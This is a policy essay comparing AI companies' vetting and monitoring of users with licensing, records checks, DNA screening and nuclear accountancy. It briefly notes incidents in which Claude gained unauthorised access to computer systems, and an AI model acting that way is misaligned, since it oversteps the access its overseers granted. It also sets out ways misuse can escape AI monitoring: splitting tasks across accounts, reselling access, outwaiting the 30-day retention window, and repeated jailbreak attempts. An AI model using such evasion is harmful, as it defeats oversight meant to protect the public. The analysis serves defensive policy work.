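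The NRC's *§ 30.33 General requirements for issuance of specific licenses* mainly requires that the law allow the purpose, that the equipment and premises be adequate, and that the applicant have the training and experience to use the material safely. An applicant who meets the requirements gets a licence, whereas OpenAI doesn't promise access to everyone who meets its programme's requirements.

The NRC has about 2,700 of these licences in force (NRC, 2026). Forty states have taken over most of this work within their borders and regulate about 20,000 more licence holders. Buying a licensed company does not avoid the check, because the NRC must consent to the sale (NRC, *Materials Licensing FAQs*).

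### Three undercover tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly tested this system by trying to cheat it. For the 2007 test, its investigators incorporated two companies that existed only on paper. One applied to the NRC and the other to a state regulator.

An NRC examiner phoned nine days later to ask for corrections. One was a promise to return the company's machines to its office between construction jobs. The investigators faxed the promise, although the company had no office, and the licence arrived about four weeks after they had applied. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) told a Senate subcommittee in *Nuclear Security* that the team did not need to leave its own office in Washington except to collect and send mail. It did have to complete a course for radiation safety officers.

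The licence allowed small amounts of americium-241 and caesium-137. It had no features to prevent forgery, so the investigators removed the limit on quantity from a copy and faxed it to two suppliers. Both agreed to sell them machines containing americium, and one offered twice as many as they wanted, with a bulk discount. Together the machines held enough americium to reach Category 3, the lowest of the three categories that the IAEA considers dangerous.

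The investigators withdrew the state application after the examiner said she would inspect the company's office and storage before granting a licence, as was standard practice in that state.

The NRC then stopped presuming that unknown applicants acted in good faith and told its staff and the states to visit them, according to *Texas Sting Operation Increases Focus on Radioactive Material* by the US law firm Pillsbury. GAO tested the new approach with three more invented companies, each with a rented but empty office. GAO's *Nuclear Security* reported in 2016 that officials refused two of them after visiting. The third applied in Texas, where an inspector found its office empty and without any security. The investigators promised to make improvements once they had a licence, and they got one, the San Antonio Current reported. They then altered the licence and got commitments from sellers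 for enough material to reach Category 2.

Visits were the most effective check in these tests. GAO got only one licence from the four applications where officials visited or said they would, and it also got one in the only case where nobody proposed a visit. Five applications are too few to estimate a failure rate. A visit helps only if the official is prepared to refuse, and the Texas inspector accepted a promise even though he had all the evidence he needed.

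In the third test, described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), the investigators used forged licences instead of applying for real ones. They set up five shell companies with websites and made the forgeries from images found on the internet, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Two US suppliers shipped Category 3 material, which the investigators refused on delivery. A foreign supplier was also ready to sell, but first asked the state regulator whether the licence was real. The regulator recognised the forgery and called the FBI.

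Sellers of radioactive material in the US must confirm a buyer's licence with the regulator for Category 1 and 2 amounts, but for the smaller Category 3 amounts they can rely on a copy from the buyer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers this acceptable because it judges danger by early deaths and injuries from radiation, which are unlikely with Category 3 amounts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also counts the cost of evacuation and cleanup. It points to a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that cost $156 million, although it involved less than a Category 3 amount of caesium. GAO has the stronger case, because a buyer can combine several Category 3 purchases into a Category 2 amount, which the NRC treats as high risk.

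Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted a rule that would have made sellers verify Category 3 licences. The commissioners were "unable to reach a decision", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), and the NRC dropped the rule. As of March 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) still listed its recommendation as open. The NRC had also postponed work on security features for the licences, such as QR codes, and expected to finish it in early 2027.

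In May 2026 the NRC proposed checking some applicants less. Users of portable gauges and some other devices could get a new kind of licence by registering, paying a fee and certifying that they understand the rules. The machines in the 2007 test seem to have been portable gauges, and GAO's fake company could probably have met all three requirements. The NRC argues that the licence would carry standard safety and security conditions. It estimates that the whole package of changes would save the industry and regulators about $3 million, or roughly $130 per licence holder, which is a small saving for giving up the check that worked best against GAO.

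### Records checks for pathogens and guns

The Federal Select Agent Program reviews a laboratory when registering it, and the FBI separately checks the people who will work there. Even someone who only has access to the freezers needs approval, according to the program's *Security Risk Assessments*.

Each person sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. The FBI searches its databases for anything that would bar them by law, such as a conviction for a serious crime, illegal drug use, unlawful presence in the country or commitment to a mental institution. The health or agriculture department then grants or refuses access. The process takes weeks, and an approval lasts for up to three years.

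At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval from the Federal Select Agent Program. During that year the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people, or about one refusal for every 234 approvals. Seven of the 18 were barred because they were in the United States unlawfully. The law requires refusal on that ground, but these cases give little idea of how well the check would find someone planning an attack.

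A gun buyer goes through a similar check much faster. At a licensed dealer, the buyer shows photo ID, gives personal details on a federal form and answers questions about criminal convictions, drug use and other legal bars to buying a gun. The dealer then contacts the FBI or a state agency, which searches three national databases. The FBI gives an answer on about nine in ten of its checks while the buyer waits. The system ran about 28 million checks in 2024, including checks for gun permits, and the FBI refuses a little over 1% of the buyers it checks.

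The buyer doesn't have to give a reason for wanting a gun, and federal law doesn't require training. If the FBI hasn't reached a decision after three business days, the dealer can normally go ahead with the sale, though buyers under 21 may have to wait longer. In April 2015 an FBI examiner failed to find a record of Dylann Roof's drug arrest that would have blocked his purchase of a pistol. The three days ran out and the dealer sold him the gun. In June he killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina.

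AI companies have the opposite default. If Anthropic misses its two-day target for a decision, the applicant keeps waiting. This is safer when a record is missing, but it gives the company less reason to hurry.

### Bruce Ivins

A records check can find only what is on record. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After investigating for several years, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent decades at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, where he worked on anthrax vaccines.

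Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The Justice Department also relied on other evidence, including Ivins's late nights in the laboratory shortly before the letters were mailed.

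If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, most checks on an applicant would not have stopped him. His identity was genuine, he was an expert, his job required anthrax and he worked in a secure government building. His expertise and access would also have made the attacks possible. The FBI began checking laboratory staff only in 2003, but Ivins continued to work with anthrax for several years after that.

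A panel led by a psychiatrist later reviewed his medical records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. He had told therapists about violent thoughts, and years earlier he had broken into the houses of a student society he was obsessed with. But he had never been convicted, so a search of criminal records would have found nothing.

Since the government revised its rules in 2012, laboratories with Tier 1 agents have had to assess whether employees are suitable before giving them access, and to keep watching for problems afterwards. Colleagues and supervisors can notice things that aren't in any database. An AI company doesn't work alongside most of its users, but it can ask employers to take responsibility for their staff, as OpenAI does for biology.

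### Checking the customer and the order

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, to a company that makes the DNA and ships it. Many of these companies confirm who the customer is and whether they belong to a genuine laboratory. They also use software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, an expert looks at the order and may ask the customer what the work is for and whether their institution has approved it.

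The two checks support each other. A stranger can easily order a gene for a harmless fluorescent protein, and a known vaccine laboratory can get part of a dangerous virus after answering some questions. Of the four older checks, DNA screening is the closest match to AI vetting, because Anthropic also screens everyone's requests with a classifier and lets vetted users get answers to more of them.

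It also has similar weaknesses. Customers can disguise an order, or split it into pieces and buy them from different companies. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, used simple tricks of this kind to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of the 38 companies they tried, 36 sent them the DNA. The fragments were harmless on their own, but together they could have helped a skilled person rebuild the virus.

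AI has made it easier to disguise an order for dangerous DNA. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of known toxins and other harmful proteins while trying to preserve their function. Some programs that screen DNA orders missed many of the new versions. After software updates, the programs caught about 97% of those most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they don't know how many would have been harmful.

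The US rules on screening have been unsettled since 2025. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy DNA from companies that screened orders and customers. Companies would at first check stretches of 200 DNA letters, and from October 2026 stretches of 50. The shorter length would make it harder to hide a dangerous sequence by cutting it up. The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed that deadline.

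Even the original framework was a condition of federal funding rather than a licence, so a company that sold only to private customers could ignore it. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan again proposed requiring federally funded institutions to use companies that screen. It also called for a way for DNA companies to share information about suspicious customers, which would help them notice someone spreading an order among several suppliers.

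### What AI companies can check

The table compares the four older checks with Anthropic's vetting for cybersecurity.

| | What the applicant submits | Who decides | How long it takes | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive material | Purpose, amounts, staff training, premises and safety plans | NRC or a state regulator | About four weeks in GAO's 2007 test | Need, competence, premises |
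| Select agents | Form and fingerprints | Health or agriculture department, after an FBI search | Weeks | Identity, record |
| Guns | Photo ID and a signed form | FBI or a state agency | Usually minutes | Identity, record |
| Made-to-order DNA | The sequence and details of the customer | The company | Longer if the sequence matches a dangerous one | Identity, institution, the order itself |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers | ID or company details, description of the work, evidence of skill for higher tiers | Anthropic, with the government for the highest tier | Target of two days or two weeks for the lower two tiers | Identity, stated need, some competence |

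AI companies' checks are strongest at verifying identity. An ID document and a live selfie cost little to check, and they would have hindered GAO's investigators, who used invented names. They would not stop someone who applied under their own name and lied about why they wanted access.

Certificates and published work can give an AI company some evidence of an applicant's competence. But GAO's investigators took a real safety course to support a false application, and a criminal can pass a real security exam. Company details are also weak evidence by themselves. GAO properly incorporated its companies in 2007, so they could have supplied a legal name and address. A new shell company would find it much harder to meet Anthropic's requirement that small testing firms show a year of registration and proof of recent client work.

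Intent is the hardest thing to check. A dishonest applicant can describe the same project as an honest one, and a criminal record check would miss most people planning a first crime. Checking premises helped GAO's examiners because a company that used radioactive gauges needed somewhere to store them. A security researcher may need only a laptop, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from a visit. Biology is an exception because an AI company could ask for proof that a laboratory exists and has passed a safety inspection.

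AI companies have one advantage over the NRC. OpenAI both approves the user and supplies the model, so it can check the approval in its own records. GAO's forged licences worked in 2022 because one organisation issued licences and another sold the material. If governments introduced a general AI licence that every supplier accepted, each supplier would need a reliable way to confirm it with the issuer, or it could accept forgeries as those sellers did.

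A user can also divide a harmful project among several AI companies, much as GAO divided its orders among suppliers. Each company might see only a harmless part. Stricter identity checks wouldn't help unless the companies also compared what they had seen.

### Error rates and scale

Suppose that one applicant in 10,000 is malicious, and that a check catches 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else. These figures are invented because nobody knows the real ones for AI.

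| Applicants | Malicious | Caught | Admitted by mistake | Honest people refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | About 100 |
| 1 million | 100 | 90 | 10 | About 10,000 |
| 300 million | 30,000 | 27,000 | 3,000 | About 3 million |

Most of what the check stops is harmless, as with Anthropic's classifiers. It refuses about 111 honest people for each malicious one it catches: (0.9999 × 0.01) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.9) ≈ 111. This ratio does not depend on the number of applicants.

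But the number of malicious people who get through depends heavily on the number of applicants. The first row is close to the size of the select agent programme. At that size, a check of this quality would probably admit nobody dangerous, and officials could deal with 100 complaints by hand. The last row is closer to the public user base of a frontier model, where the same check would admit 3,000 malicious people. Spending ten minutes on each of the 3 million wrongful refusals would take staff 500,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 300 people.

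Lowering one error rate does not reduce the other kind of error. If the company reduced wrongful refusals from 1% to 0.1%, it would refuse about 11 honest people for each malicious applicant it caught, instead of 111, but it would still admit 3,000 malicious users out of 300 million applicants. If it instead caught 99% of malicious applicants, 300 would get through, but it would still refuse 3 million honest people.

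The example also assumes that everyone applies once. Anthropic lets people try again after seven days, which is fair to honest applicants who left out a document. But a malicious applicant with an independent 10% chance of approval each time would have about a 52% chance of getting in within seven attempts. A company can reduce this risk by recording earlier applications, provided its identity check can recognise the same person under a new account.

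Real applicants would also differ between the rows. A programme that unlocks hacking abilities may attract a larger share of criminals than a general chatbot. Fewer honest people would then be refused for each criminal caught, but a larger share of those approved would be criminals. This is a good reason to vet users only for the dangerous abilities, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. With a few thousand applicants, staff have time to phone an employer or ask for proof of a client's permission, which they could not do for 300 million.

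## How use is watched after access is granted

Any check on applicants lets some of the wrong people through, and an honest licence holder can later lose material or employ a thief. Regulators therefore keep watching after they grant access. Nuclear inspectors measure material, while biological regulators count vials and visit laboratories. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can record everything its customers ask it.

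### Balancing the books on plutonium

Nuclear material accountancy works like stock-taking in a shop. A plant's operator calculates how much material should be in the plant by taking the amount measured at the last stock-take, adding what has arrived since and subtracting what has left. The operator then measures what is actually there, and the difference is called material unaccounted for.

An invented fuel plant might have these figures for one year:

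| Entry | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120.0 kg |
| Plus receipts | 300.0 kg |
| Minus shipments and measured waste | 290.0 kg |
| Amount that should be there | 130.0 kg |
| Closing stock, as measured | 128.8 kg |
| Unexplained difference | 1.2 kg |

The 1.2 kg may still be in the plant. Scales and chemical tests are slightly inaccurate, and some plutonium settles as dust in pipes and filters. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.8 kg, a plant that had lost nothing would still show a gap of 1.2 kg or more in about one year out of 15. A gap of 4 kg would be five standard deviations, far too large for measurement error to explain.

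A thief could take 0.8 kg a year and stay within the normal error each time. After ten years the thefts would total 8 kg, while independent errors would typically total about 2.5 kg because they partly cancel out. Inspectors therefore check the running total as well as each year's result.

Large plants are harder to check because measurement errors grow with the amount of material. A plant that handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. In 1994 the plutonium unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, reached about 70 kg. Most of it turned out to be stuck inside the equipment.

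IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with the reports its government has sent them, then measure a sample of the material themselves. Reactor fuel comes in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, so inspectors can mostly count it. Between visits they rely on cameras and tamper-proof seals. They aim to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, spent fuel within three months and low-enriched uranium within a year, because a country would need progressively longer to turn each into a weapon.

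These accounts cover only what a country declares. Before 1991 Iraq passed inspections of its declared material while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Many countries have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. If the inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't take the material away.

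### Counting vials of something that grows

Accounting by quantity doesn't work for living pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* describes an ordinary case in which a researcher takes a vial of bacteria from the freezer, uses a little to start several new cultures and puts the vial back. The freezer still holds the same number of vials, but the laboratory now has far more bacteria. A single cell that divides every half hour can produce about 17 million in 12 hours, so a thief needs only an amount too small for anyone to notice it missing.

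The Federal Select Agent Program still requires a record of every vial in long-term storage, which generally means material that the laboratory hasn't used for about 30 days. Laboratories can group related samples, such as 14 vials of infected mouse lung, under one reference number if the record gives the total. They can also seal boxes that they rarely open, but the program's inspectors may break the seals and count the vials. Laboratories don't need to keep this inventory for cultures in a current experiment. For toxins, they record how much is left in each container after every use, much as a nuclear plant would.

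An inventory doesn't cover vials that nobody has recorded. The Scientist reported, for example, that a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health found decades-old vials of smallpox in 2014.

Regulators therefore also watch the people, rooms and shipments. A laboratory needs approval before each transfer, and inspectors can arrive unannounced. The laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release. A release means that an agent has escaped its primary containment or exposed a worker.

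At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered with the Federal Select Agent Program, which carried out 196 inspections that year. It received nine reports of losses and none of theft. One laboratory recovered its missing material, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors, such as failing to note that someone had used or destroyed a vial. The lack of reported thefts is reassuring, but it isn't strong evidence that nothing was stolen, because taking a drop from a vial wouldn't change the number of vials.

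There were also 273 reports of releases, 190 of them from unregistered laboratories, which may handle a patient's sample before anyone knows what is in it. 945 people received medical checks or treatment after possible exposure, and none fell ill.

The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024. It referred one organisation for investigation over its inventory and records, which could lead to a fine. Another began a voluntary plan to correct serious problems under close monitoring. Without such a plan, a laboratory normally has 30 days to fix the problems before it risks suspension.

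Inspection also depends on government staff being at work. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days, down from 100% in each of the previous three years. Nearly all the late reports followed a 43-day lapse in government funding that autumn. Two inspections found problems serious enough for an urgent warning, and the programme sent both warnings on time.

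### What an AI company can see and do

A hosted model runs on the company's computers, so the company can record every request, look for suspicious patterns and suspend an account in the middle of a task. It can also change the model for everyone at once, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable 5 a new classifier, whereas no nuclear regulator can quickly make all the world's fuel rods safer.

Withdrawing access is equally fast. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the evening of 12 June, the day the government's directive arrived, according to *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026). By contrast, a laboratory that wants to leave the select agent programme still holds its agents, and must first prove that it has destroyed them or transferred them to another registered laboratory.

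An AI customer loses access to the model as soon as the company closes the account, but keeps every answer already received, including any working exploit. Suspending an account therefore works best if the company notices misuse early. It works only for hosted models, since nobody can monitor a copy that a user has downloaded.

### Thirty days of records

Before Fable 5, some businesses used Claude with zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic discarded prompts and answers after processing them. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for customers who used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Ordinary subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

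Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If Anthropic discarded each request immediately, it couldn't see that these attempts belonged together, or that many small tasks made up an espionage campaign.

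Software does most of the reviewing. By default no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, the software flags it. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, and businesses could keep their old terms only by staying on older models. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the new models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them.

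Anthropic said, more mildly, that many customers had found retention "difficult". Some firms have strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. If another company stores their data, they may also have to notify all their own customers and amend contracts.

On 1 September Anthropic announced a different arrangement, designed with more than 100 business customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a bank could keep the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software would examine a rolling window of activity for signs of stolen passwords or attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would send any warning straight to the bank, whose staff would investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay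 in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find people to deal with the warnings.

Willing's headline exaggerates the change. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default minimum retention period, including for Fable 5.2. Eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models without retention while Anthropic introduces the new system. Anthropic's classifiers still check these businesses' requests as they arrive, and the company can end the exception if someone misuses it.

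### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI is trying to solve the same problem with a system called Private Safety Processing. It looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined signal without revealing the prompts or answers. Customers can keep the records on their own computers, or OpenAI can store them encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

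The two systems differ in who receives the warning. Anthropic's approach is to warn the customer, which makes sense if someone has stolen a bank employee's login, because the bank can phone the employee and check. It is weaker if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, because they would receive the warning about themselves. In that case, OpenAI's approach would at least let OpenAI learn that something was wrong, although it might have to ask the customer for the evidence.

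OpenAI's trusted access agreement for cybersecurity relies heavily on the customer. OpenAI approves particular user IDs and API keys (the secret codes that connect a customer's software to the model). The customer is responsible for everything done with them and may not sell access to the model's abilities without OpenAI's written consent.

The agreement allows OpenAI to demand more documents or impose new conditions at any time, but it doesn't specify how OpenAI will record or review prompts. The customer must report suspected misuse, much as a laboratory must report a missing vial. A regulator can check on the laboratory by counting its vials, but OpenAI needs some record of the requests to check what its customer has done.

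### How misuse escapes monitoring

An attacker using a stolen account looks like a vetted user, so the company has to notice changes in behaviour, such as an accountant's account being used at three in the morning to ask about industrial control systems. Anthropic found that thefts of business customers' credentials were hard to detect without this kind of monitoring. It is harder to protect a security tester's account this way, because the tester's normal work already resembles an attack.

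Someone may also resell access by passing other people's requests through one approved account. The AI company sees only one customer making unusually varied requests. If the company closes the account, it cuts off everyone using it but doesn't learn who they were, and it can't easily ban them because they never had accounts of their own.

A careful attacker can also spread a harmful project over several accounts with the same AI provider. One account might ask for a summary of a target company's public job adverts, another for an explanation of the software they mention, and a third for help testing that software. Each request could come from a jobseeker, a student or a system administrator. The provider would have no reason to worry until it connected the accounts, perhaps through a shared payment card or similar wording.

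Keeping records longer makes patterns across requests easier to find. Nuclear accountants can compare results over many years, but Anthropic normally deletes unflagged business records for its covered models after 30 days. An attacker who waited five weeks between steps could escape any check that relies on comparing stored requests. Keeping records for a year would help, but a thief or a court could then obtain far more of the customer's work. If the company keeps no records, it can still block a request that is dangerous by itself, but it loses most of its ability to find a pattern later.

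In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models. Major companies have already deployed the technology for 15 of them commercially. But Ansari found that these 15 are ready only when the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium capabilities. None of the 20 was adequate against a powerful state that ran the model itself.

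### Who checks the watcher

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to the customers they monitor, so suspending a large one costs them money. The IAEA doesn't have this conflict of interest, because it doesn't sell plutonium to the plants it inspects. The companies also have good reasons to catch misuse, including their reputations and the risk of another government directive. But customers have influence over how the companies monitor them. Anthropic, for example, announced a less intrusive system within three months of introducing its retention rule.

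AI monitoring is also more intrusive than an inventory. A list of vials reveals little about a scientist's ideas, while a month of prompts may contain a lawyer's strategy or a doctor's doubts about a diagnosis. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects privacy much more directly than monitoring how a company trains a model, and that the law has developed more slowly than the technology. (Whether questions to an AI deserve special protection as part of a person's thinking is a separate matter.)

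Government inspection does not guarantee independence either. The Scientist reported that GAO once concluded that the select agent programme "does not meet our key elements of effective oversight", partly because it lacked independence. The departments that run the programme also have their own laboratories. But GAO could examine the programme and publish its criticism, and the programme publishes yearly figures for inspections and losses. AI companies have no general duty to publish such figures about their vetted users.

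No public inspectorate regularly checks whether Anthropic or OpenAI notices misuse by customers or treats large and small customers alike. The government's tests before release cover the models and their safeguards. Anthropic has planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but this concerns incidents in which Claude itself gained unauthorised access to computer systems. The external auditors that AI developers have agreed to hire by 31 December could also examine customer monitoring, if the companies give them access to the records.

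## How copies and substitutes weaken a gate

An applicant Anthropic turns down can download an open-weight model instead, so the value of vetting depends on how long copies and substitutes take to appear.

### Plutonium and model weights

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear controls work because suppliers can withhold scarce material. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without something like plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and few countries can make either. Those countries act as an export cartel. They help others run reactors but refuse anyone who seems to want a bomb, which works only if buyers can't get the material elsewhere.

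A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. An inventory check like those at nuclear plants would not detect the theft. Knowledge of how to train models also spreads through published research and staff who change jobs.

Substitutes also matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers points out that even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI model rises gradually with its quality. A criminal who can't get the best model loses only the difference between it and the next best.

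### Chips and the cost of training

The usual reply is that advanced chips are scarce even if models are not. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. This scarcity holds China back. *Our latest work*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

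Training at the frontier is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the cost has risen 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which very few organisations can afford.

But chips are much harder to track than plutonium. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were similar to H100s, they could fill seven clusters, each able to perform 10²⁶ operations in five months. Export rules also change. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip far above the 2023 export threshold, to approved Chinese customers.

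Developers who follow the leaders also need fewer chips. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In its May 2026 data, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored 148, just below the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Kimi's training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but it would have to be about eleven times too high for the two models to have used the same amount of computation.

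Chip scarcity affects who reaches a new level of capability first much more than who reaches it six months later. Once a developer publishes a model, people can use it without training their own. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation is one cheap way for a developer to catch up with a stronger model. The developer sends that model a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, all without needing the stronger model's weights.

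A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would provide 2 billion tokens of training text. At, say, $25 per million tokens, they would cost $50,000, which is little for an AI company. The developer still needs a good model to start with, and that model learns mainly from what the answers contain. Distilling the public Fable 5 would therefore directly teach a model little about writing exploits, because Fable doesn't give those answers. It could still improve the model's programming, which is useful for hacking. Copying from Mythos through a vetted account would be far more valuable.

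In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a suggestion by the security firm Graphistry that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Graphistry's claim is only a suspicion, and models can give similar answers for other reasons, such as training on the same web pages.

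### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that performs as well as a given open one. For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used both short tasks and "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step, and published its results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, also assessed GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* used Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability. The newest result is from 8 December 2026, in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*.

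| Open model | Ability | Comparable closed model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open models since January 2026 | Overall | Various | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months | AISI |
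| GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | Frontier models of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights published November 2026) | Cyber ranges | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months | AISI |

The lag is roughly four to seven months. Through most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking, so the gap narrowed and has since stayed about the same. AISI has fewer cyber ranges than short tasks, so it considers the ranges weaker evidence. The ranges also have no active defenders, so success on them does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

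A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving quickly. In a joint UK-US test in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on hacking, while the best US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. These results make the title of Uren's June newsletter, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, look premature. The first open model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges arrived in November, so an attacker without access to Mythos 5 had to use a weaker model for about five months.

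Z.ai briefly restricted access to GLM-5.3. In August, it gave the model only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By 17 September, CAISI was assessing it as an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the US government's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't cover open models. A US rule would have had little power over a Chinese company anyway.

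Open models also help defenders, including any that Anthropic and OpenAI have turned down. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, thinks this benefit is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

### Falling costs

An attacker must also be able to afford the substitute. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that rate applied to a task that costs $100,000 today, the task would cost about $7,700 in a year and about $590 in two years. Someone with a modest income could then pay for a project that only a government or a large criminal group could afford before.

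How fast prices fall depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that they fall by a factor of five to ten each year, at which rate the $100,000 task would cost $1,000 to $4,000 after two years. It also cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of maths problems and only a 3.2-fold fall on another.

These estimates cover the cost of running a model, not of training it. They apply only to scores that some model has already reached, because a task no AI can do yet has no price that could fall. They leave out what else an attacker must do, such as find a way to reach the target and avoid arrest. Many of the cheaper models are also closed and have safeguards, so they may refuse an attacker's requests regardless of price.

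AISI compared the prices of open models and earlier closed models on hacking tasks that both models in each pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. This 2.5-fold fall is close to the 2.4-fold fall that Epoch AI's rate implies for four months. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a 45-fold fall. These are advertised prices on a limited set of tasks, but they suggest that cost will not keep attackers out for long after an open model has the ability they want.

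### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government has tried to control the spread of software before. Until 1996 it classed most encryption software as a munition, because strong encryption stopped its intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages. From 1992, companies could easily get permission to export certain products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A computer can try every 40-bit key, since there are only about 1.1 trillion, but each extra bit doubles the number. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave Americans a version with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit protection.

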